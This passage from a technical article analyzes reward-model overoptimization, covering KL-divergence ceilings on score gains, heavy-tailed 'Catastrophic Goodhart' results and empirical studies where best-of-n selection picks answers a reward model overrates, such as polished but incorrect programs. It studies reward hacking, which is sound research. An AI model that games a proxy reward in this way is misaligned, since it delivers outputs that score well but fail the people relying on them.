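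### A ceiling for every method

KL also limits how far any method can raise the average score. Let the original scores have mean zero, and suppose some method produces a new distribution of outputs. For any s > 0, construct a third distribution by multiplying each output's original probability by e^(sX) and rescaling so that the total is 1. This is called exponential tilting. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the divergence of the new distribution from the tilted one is at least zero. Written out, that is

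KL − s × (new average score) + ln(original average of e^(sX)) ≥ 0.

If the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter sigma, the last term is at most s² sigma²/2. Rearranging and choosing s = √(2 KL)/sigma, as in the proof for the best of n scores but with KL in place of ln n, gives the ceiling

gain in average score ≤ sigma √(2 KL).

This ceiling applies to sampling, training and any other method, because the proof doesn't depend on how the new distribution was produced. Mroueh, who gives the ceiling for language models, stresses that a better algorithm can't exceed it. An algorithm can reach a given KL more efficiently, but the tail still limits how much the score can rise at that KL.

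For normal scores with standard deviation 1, best-of-n already comes close.

| n | KL in nats | Ceiling on the average score | Average of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 5.06 | 4.86 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 6.28 | 6.09 |

Exponential tilting reaches the ceiling exactly, because it shifts a normal distribution upwards without changing its spread. The tilted distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so at 10 nats, perfect training would beat best-of-n by only 0.2 standard deviations.

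*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that when scores lie between 0 and R, the gain in average score is at most R√(KL/2). This bound is useful only at small KL, because above 2 nats it exceeds R, and the average can't rise by more than R.

### Heavier tails

Exponential scores aren't sub-Gaussian, but the tilting proof still works for them with a larger bound on the average of e^(sX). Mroueh's ceiling for such "sub-gamma" scores is

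gain ≤ sigma √(2 KL) + c × KL,

where c describes how slowly the tail falls. For exponential scores sigma and c are both 1, so the ceiling at 10 nats is 14.5. The most that any method can actually gain is 12.6, by tilting, and best-of-60,000 gains 10.6.

With a heavy tail, the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0, so the proof fails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the ceiling itself does not hold. For any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean, any target average M and any KL budget, however small, some distribution stays within the budget and has an average score above M.

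They construct it by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. Candidates above t score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/(1 − F(t))).

In a heavy tail, ln(1/(1 − F(t))) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The gain doesn't shrink, and c can be arbitrarily large.

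A Pareto score with alpha = 3 has an average of 1.5 and exceeds a million about once in 10^18 draws. If a method raises that probability to one in 10,000, the average score rises to about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. At the same KL divergence, the average of a sub-Gaussian score could rise by at most 0.08 sigma.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, because the density of the winner's percentile is at most n, whereas the Pareto example makes some outputs 10^14 times as likely. Such an increase adds little to KL, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, because those outputs are still rare. A Rényi divergence gives large ratios more weight. The order-2 version averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm, and is 23 nats in the Pareto example.

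Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the score when its tail falls off like e^(−x^k), even when k is below 1 and the tail is heavy. They also prove that best-of-n gains on such scores grow no faster than (ln n)^(1/k). In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, penalizing a higher-order Rényi divergence kept the proxy score closer to the score it was meant to approximate than a KL penalty did.

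Kwa and colleagues prove that harmful low-KL distributions exist, but they write that whether training finds one depends on the dynamics of training. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence was less clear but compatible with a light tail. Samples of that size give little information about the tail beyond the top 1 in 30,000. Also, a model that accepts only texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. A heavy tail here therefore means one that looks heavy over the range a method can reach.

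Taking the logarithm of the score can remove the problem, since it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. Best-of-n still picks the same output after this change, but a method that maximizes an average score will favor different ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. If its designers clip those profits to a fixed range, the agent gets no extra reward for gains above the range and no extra penalty for losses below it. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without apparent harm.

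### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how scores change with KL in models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human judgements were too expensive. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on preference labels from the gold model, then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy.

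With d = √KL, the gold score followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b), and larger proxy models had smaller values of b, which put the peak further out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and then tested it with up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The prediction held.

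No simple formula fitted the proxy scores well, but at high KL they seemed to grow roughly in proportion to √KL, as one would expect from a normal tail.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same change in score. Some changes to a model's output, such as a new style, can add to the KL without affecting the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

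### Can a finite search reach the extremes?

One objection to warnings about the maximum of a proxy is that no real search gets close to it. This objection is strongest when the scores have a light tail and the searcher can only draw independent candidates. A billion machines that each score a billion candidates per second would score about 3 × 10^27 candidates in a century. If the scores are normal, the best of these would typically be 11 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.75 for a search of a million candidates. Even the century-long search would almost certainly not come within one point of the maximum of the 50-mark grader discussed earlier.

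Sampling theory supports the claim that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL divergence. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, in a fairly general setting, estimating averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another takes about e^KL samples, and that far fewer are not enough. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the result to rare events and calls e^KL the critical sample size. For the top fraction p of candidates, KL is ln(1/p), so e^KL is 1/p, which is the average number of draws needed to get one of them.

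This rule can also badly underestimate how many samples are needed, even when the KL is low. According to the error bound in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), a sample somewhat larger than e^KL is reliable only if the logarithm of the probability ratio rarely rises far above its average. In the Pareto example, the KL is 0.003 nats, so the rule predicts that a handful of samples should be enough, but the candidates responsible for the high average turn up once in 10^18 draws.

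The objection has been published only in part. OpenAI comes closest, in a post that describes best-of-n as suited only to "a small amount of optimization" because its KL grows like ln n. OpenAI makes this point to recommend reinforcement learning when more optimization is needed. Kortum has a related result in economics, that thin tails stop growth. Neither concludes that a finite search is safe from the extremes of a proxy.

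Whether the tail is heavy or light, a search over n candidates returns one from about the top 1/n. With a heavy tail, the best score can be enormous after a modest search, which matters a great deal when the score is money or damage. But a heavy tail doesn't make the search any more likely to find a strange kind of candidate that occurs once in 10^60 draws. Nor does a light tail stop the search from returning a strange kind that is much more common and outranks the rest, like the scoring errors in the docking screens.

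Even a search budget that doubles every year adds only 0.69 nats a year, so going from 10 nats to 100 would take 130 years. Jones's combinatorial growth would be much faster, but only if there were a way to avoid scoring candidates one by one.

Such methods exist, and they are the most serious problem for the objection. The number of draws grows as e^KL for a searcher who always draws from the original source. A breeder instead sows seed from each year's tallest plants, and each step of reinforcement learning starts from a model that the previous steps have already changed. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, a run that reaches 10 nats would reach 40 if it were twice as long, while best-of-n would have to go from 60,000 drafts to about 6 × 10^17. If the proxy score also keeps rising in proportion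 to √KL, it rises in proportion to the number of steps, so the effort needed for a higher score no longer grows exponentially.

Selecting a text piece by piece has a similar effect. Suppose a draft has ten paragraphs whose scores are independent, normal and equally variable, and the total score is their sum. A program that writes 64 versions of each paragraph and keeps the best one produces as much text as 64 full drafts. Its average total is 7.4 standard deviations above the mean, which would take about nine trillion complete drafts to match. The gain is much smaller for real texts, because paragraphs depend on each other and graders are poor at judging fragments. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing among blocks of text generally gives a similar trade-off between score and KL with about a tenth as many samples.

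In an even more extreme example, Kwa and colleagues used a guided search that repeatedly replaces tokens in a text to raise its reward-model score. After 1,000 rounds, the best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model they compared it with. Sampling that text from the language model would take around 10^582 attempts, while the guided search took a few hours on one processor.

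The text found by guided search scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection of high scorers raises the average far more for the same KL. The guided search reached text far less probable than anything sampling could reach, but this added few points to the reward score.

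## Whether the top scorers are good candidates or errors

A search can reach a high score by finding a good candidate or one that the proxy overrates. To see which is more likely, we can divide the candidates into good and bad, such as correct and incorrect answers to a mathematics problem. If a share p of the source's output is good, a search of n candidates contains about np good ones and n(1 − p) bad ones. The winner is good exactly when the highest score among the good candidates exceeds the highest score among the bad ones. Each of these two maxima has its own growth law as n increases.

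### How the race can end

Yano and colleagues compare the gap between the good and bad groups' typical best scores with a(n), the random variation around those scores. The chance that the winner is good approaches 1 if the good group's lead grows without limit relative to a(n), and 0 if the bad group's lead does. If the ratio of the gap to a(n) approaches a constant, the chance approaches a value between 0 and 1.

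An equivalent test, which Gui and colleagues use, looks at one candidate at a time. A candidate with score s has odds of being good equal to

p/(1 − p) × f_good(s)/f_bad(s),

where the two f's are the score densities of the groups. A larger search returns a higher score, so the result depends on what happens to the density ratio as s rises.

If both groups have power-law tails, the group with the smaller tail index almost always supplies the top scorer when n is large enough, however low its average score. If the tail indices are equal but good candidates score twice as high as bad ones, the ratio of good to bad density at high scores approaches 2^alpha. With alpha = 3 and half of all candidates good, the top scorer is good in 89% of large searches, and drawing more candidates doesn't change that. If both groups have the same maximum score, the group with the smaller endpoint exponent beta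 almost always supplies the top scorer when n is large enough.

A heavy tail isn't bad in itself, then. A search benefits from one if it belongs to the good candidates.

### Normal scores and the crossover

If good and bad candidates both have normally distributed scores, the top scorer in a large enough search will almost always come from the group with the wider spread, even if that group has the lower mean. The means determine which group it comes from only when the spreads are equal. In a small search, the means matter more. Going from one candidate to two makes a good pick more likely if a random good candidate outscores a random bad one more than half the time, which for normal scores requires only that good candidates have the higher mean. So if good candidates have the higher mean and bad ones the wider spread, adding candidates first raises the chance of picking a good one and then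 lowers it.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada estimate when the bad candidates catch up by using the simplest growth law for each group, mean + spread × √(2 ln n), where the spread is the standard deviation. The two typical best scores are equal when

mean gap = spread gap × √(2 ln n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((mean gap)²/(2 × (spread gap)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, reducing the spread gap from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the crossover n* from about 260 to about 270,000.

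Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate, not as the best number of candidates to draw. The two can differ greatly. Suppose half the candidates are good, with mean 1 and spread 1, and the other half are bad, with mean 0 and spread 1.3. Numerical integration gives the following results.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
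| 4,700 | 48% |
| 1 million | 14% |

The best search size is about 15 candidates, and at n* the top scorer is still a good candidate nearly two-thirds of the time. The typical best scores of the good candidates and the errors don't meet until about 4,700 candidates, which is later than n* because √(2 ln n) overestimates the best of n normal scores. If the spreads differ by 0.2, they meet at about seven million.

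The formula also leaves out p, the share of candidates that are good. If p is 5% and nothing else changes, even a candidate with the most favourable score has only a 12% chance of being good, however large the search.

In synthetic tests with normal scores, Yano and colleagues set p at 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% and tried all four combinations of higher or lower mean and wider or narrower spread. Accuracy rose and fell as the theory predicts, and they report that n* closely matched the best search size. Given the example above, it seems safer to read n* as a rough indication of scale.

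When the good candidates have the wider spread, the failure rate falls roughly as n^−(r² − 1), where r is the ratio of the good candidates' spread to the bad candidates' spread. With r = 1.2, halving the failure rate takes about five times as many candidates. A perfect checker would fail only when the search contained no good candidate, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, conclude that as n grows, the winner's average true value either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. This is right for two normal groups but not in general. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's average true value can change direction no more often than the curve of average true value against score percentile, and that curve may change direction several times. If the top tenth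 of scores is mostly bad but the top one in a million is mostly good, the winner's average true value can rise, fall and rise again.

### When error is independent of true value

Many true values are a matter of degree. Gui and colleagues therefore also study a model in which

score = true value + error,

where the true value has a minimum and a maximum and the error is independent of it. Consider a candidate that scores 10. It might have a true value of 1 and an error of 9, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The first explanation needs a smaller error, and how much more likely that makes it depends on the tail of the error distribution.

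| Error distribution | How much likelier 9 is than 10 | How much likelier 99 is than 100 | True value of the winner in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 times | 10^43 times | approaches the maximum |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Power law, alpha = 3 | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | returns to the average |

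In the simplest case, half of all candidates have a true value of 1 and the rest have 0. As the number of candidates grows, the share of winners with a true value of 1 approaches 100% for normal error, 73% for Laplace error (which has exponential tails on both sides) and 50% for power-law error. The winner is again the larger of two maxima, one from the good candidates and one from the bad, and the good candidates' scores have the same distribution as the bad candidates' but shifted up by one point. With enough candidates, that one point nearly always decides the winner under normal error but makes almost no difference under power-law error.

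Under normal error, winners improve slowly as candidates are added. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, about 6% of winners are bad with 100 candidates and about 0.5% with a million. If true values are instead spread evenly over a range, the winner's average shortfall from the maximum shrinks like 1/√(ln n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. Under Laplace error, every candidate that scores above 1 has the same 73% chance of being good. Once a search reliably reaches that score, adding candidates doesn't change the winner's chance of being good.

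Only the heavy-tailed case, which includes lognormal error, has a best search size. Gui and colleagues calculate it for errors that follow Student's t distribution when half of all candidates are good. The best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these figures.

They checked the theory on simulated searches of up to 512 candidates, using 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the top scorer's average true value rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, at every correlation between score and true value they tried. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak came at 12 candidates when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95, so a more accurate score delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, no decline appeared by 512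 candidates, although in theory one must come eventually.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, had already proved a related result for true values without a maximum. As a threshold t rises, the average true value of the candidates scoring above it approaches the average for all candidates if the error has a heavy tail, heavier than the true value's tail by more than a factor proportional to t. The result also requires the true value to have a finite average and the error's tail to be reasonably regular. Thomas and Kwa later worked with Garriga-Alonso on the corresponding problem for training with a KL penalty.

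The condition about a factor proportional to t matters because a rare good candidate can have an extremely high true value. Suppose the error has a tail index of 2 and the true value a tail index of 4. Among candidates that score above 100, about one in 10,000 scores that high because of its true value. Each of these has a true value of more than 100, but together they add only about 0.01 to the average true value. If the true value's tail index is 2.5 instead, their share is about a tenth, and they add 10 points or more. In this second case, as the threshold rises further, almost every top scorer is an error, but the average true value keeps growing.

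Thomas and Kwa also prove the opposite result for very light-tailed errors. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the top scorers grows without limit.

If the error is independent of the true value, selecting candidates by score is never worse on average than picking at random, so at worst the search gains nothing. For any given error x, a score above t means a true value above t − x, and imposing a minimum on the true value can't lower its average.

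### When error depends on true value

The main objection to this model is that errors are seldom independent of true value. People choose a proxy because it works on ordinary candidates, and it may fail completely on unusual ones. A reader who judges honest proposals well may give the highest marks to a worthless proposal written to manipulate readers. In the docking screens, too, the largest errors came from particular kinds of molecule.

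Even an unbiased grader can then make selection worse than random. Thomas and Kwa construct an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value. Good candidates get accurate scores, but errors grow rapidly as true value falls and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The top scorers are therefore bad candidates with large positive errors.

Removing some of the error can also make the top scorers worse. Suppose true values are standard normal and the grader adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 2. Candidates that score 10 then have an average true value of 2. Now suppose the grader becomes perfectly accurate for every candidate with a true value below −1 or above 1. A score of 10 must then come from either a candidate with a true value of 10 or a candidate with a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error. The first kind is so much rarer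 that nearly every candidate that scores 10 has a true value of at most 1.

Gui and colleagues give a general rule for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on the true value. As n grows, the winner's true value approaches the level with the widest spread. If that level is the worst one, selection eventually returns the worst candidates. As with two normal groups, this happens because the effect of the spread on the logarithm of the density at a score of s grows like s², while the effect of the true value grows only like s.

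They also simulated this, with true values between −1.73 and 1.73 and an error spread about seven times as wide for the worst candidates as for the best. In four of six settings, the winner's average true value rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew to 512. The largest fall was 1.94 points. Since no true value exceeds 1.73, the winner's average in that setting must have ended below zero, the average for all candidates. In one of the four settings, the proxy ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

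Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two particular kinds of dependence. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average true value of candidates that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m when the two are independent, 0.62m with a covariance of 0.3, and 0.78m with a covariance of −0.3. A negative covariance raises the value because a good candidate tends to be underrated, so it needs an even higher true value to reach the threshold.

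Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light, but they assume that true value varies more than error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, their formula can give the opposite result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected true value is −0.25m, which falls as the score m rises.

Their second example combines an exponential true value V with a power-law error that tends to be larger for worse candidates. In terms of the error's tail index alpha and its smallest possible value h, the chance that the error exceeds x is

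exp(−V × ((x/h)^alpha − 1)).

Among candidates whose error exceeds x, the average true value is (x/h)^(−alpha). This average falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as the score rises. If error and true value were independent, it would only return to its overall average of 1.

At a given score, the fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, which Majka and El-Mhamdi stress is the reverse of the usual pattern. But (x/h)^(−alpha) is also the share of all candidates with errors that large, so in a large enough search of n candidates, the winner's average true value is about 2/n for every alpha. A lighter tail still has an advantage, because it takes a larger search before errors outgrow true values. These two worked examples aren't a general theory of dependent errors, but they show that knowing both tails isn't enough to tell whether selection helps.

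### Tests on real reward scores

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on a public dataset of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers. The table sorts the cases by which group had the higher mean and which had the wider spread.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | What normal scores would imply as n grows | Share of cases |
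|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | accuracy rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | accuracy rises, then falls towards zero | 71% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | accuracy falls towards zero | 10% |

If the scores were normal, selection would eventually fail in about four cases out of five. Yet overall accuracy kept rising as far as the researchers measured it. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 answers to 36.4% at 256 and 39.5% at 8,192.

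One reason is that many crossovers occur only at very large n. Applying the formula for n* to that model's average means and variances gives about 125 candidates for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the harder MATH problems, it gives about 25,000 with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 10^330 with answers from an older model, Pythia-12B. These figures are only illustrative, since the averages hide differences between problems. In the Pythia-12B case, the variances were 19 and 20, and a slight change in either would move the crossover by many powers of ten.

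Another reason is that variance counts both tails, while only the upper tail affects which answer scores highest. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers stretched further below their centre than above it. Much of their extra spread therefore came from answers that scored too low to be selected. The normal distribution also fit many score sets poorly. For the same Skywork model on the Pythia answers, the normal distribution passed a standard test of fit in 41% of cases for correct answers and only 9% for incorrect ones.

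Some problems did show the predicted decline. On the subset where the researchers identified reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model was 15.7% at 32 answers, 16.2% at 256 and 4.9% at 8,192. Part of this drop probably comes from choosing the subset by its outcome. The 4.9% figure also rests on little independent data, mostly one answer per problem, because a draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 usually includes the pool's highest scorer.

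Yano and colleagues also tried using the crossover to decide when to stop drawing answers. Since the program has no labels for which answers are correct, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. With a different reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, and a budget of 8,192 answers, stopping this way raised accuracy on the problems with reward hacking from 5.7% to 11.6%. Accuracy over all problems rose from 34.3% to 35.0%, with 32% fewer answers drawn.

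Gui and colleagues found few failures in smaller pools. In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored them. When a reward model was given both the question and the answer, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy. The one clear failure came from a deliberately artificial condition, in which the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given only the answer. On MATH, its accuracy peaked at four answers and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. The missing question may not have caused this decline, because showing the answer alone also changed the conversation format, and replacing the question with a placeholder produced no statistically supported decline.

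Their other experiment used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

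With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on those problems peaked at two programs and had fallen by 5.9 points at 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered accuracy from the start. The drop was 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. The evidence for the remaining two reward models was weaker.

The six graders were poor overall, not just near the top of their range. Each ranked a correct program above an incorrect one between 39% and 54% of the time, about as well as a coin toss or worse. Across all 65 combinations, ordinary ranking accuracy and the measure based only on top scores were about equally good at predicting where a limit on n would help. The incorrect programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does.

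The two sets of results differ partly because of pool size. Most of the decline in the 10,000-answer pools came after the first 256 answers, and neither of the smaller pools had more than 256. The results also differ because Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy averaged over a whole task, and problems where selection keeps helping can hide problems where it fails. In the larger pools, too, average accuracy rose while accuracy on some problems collapsed.
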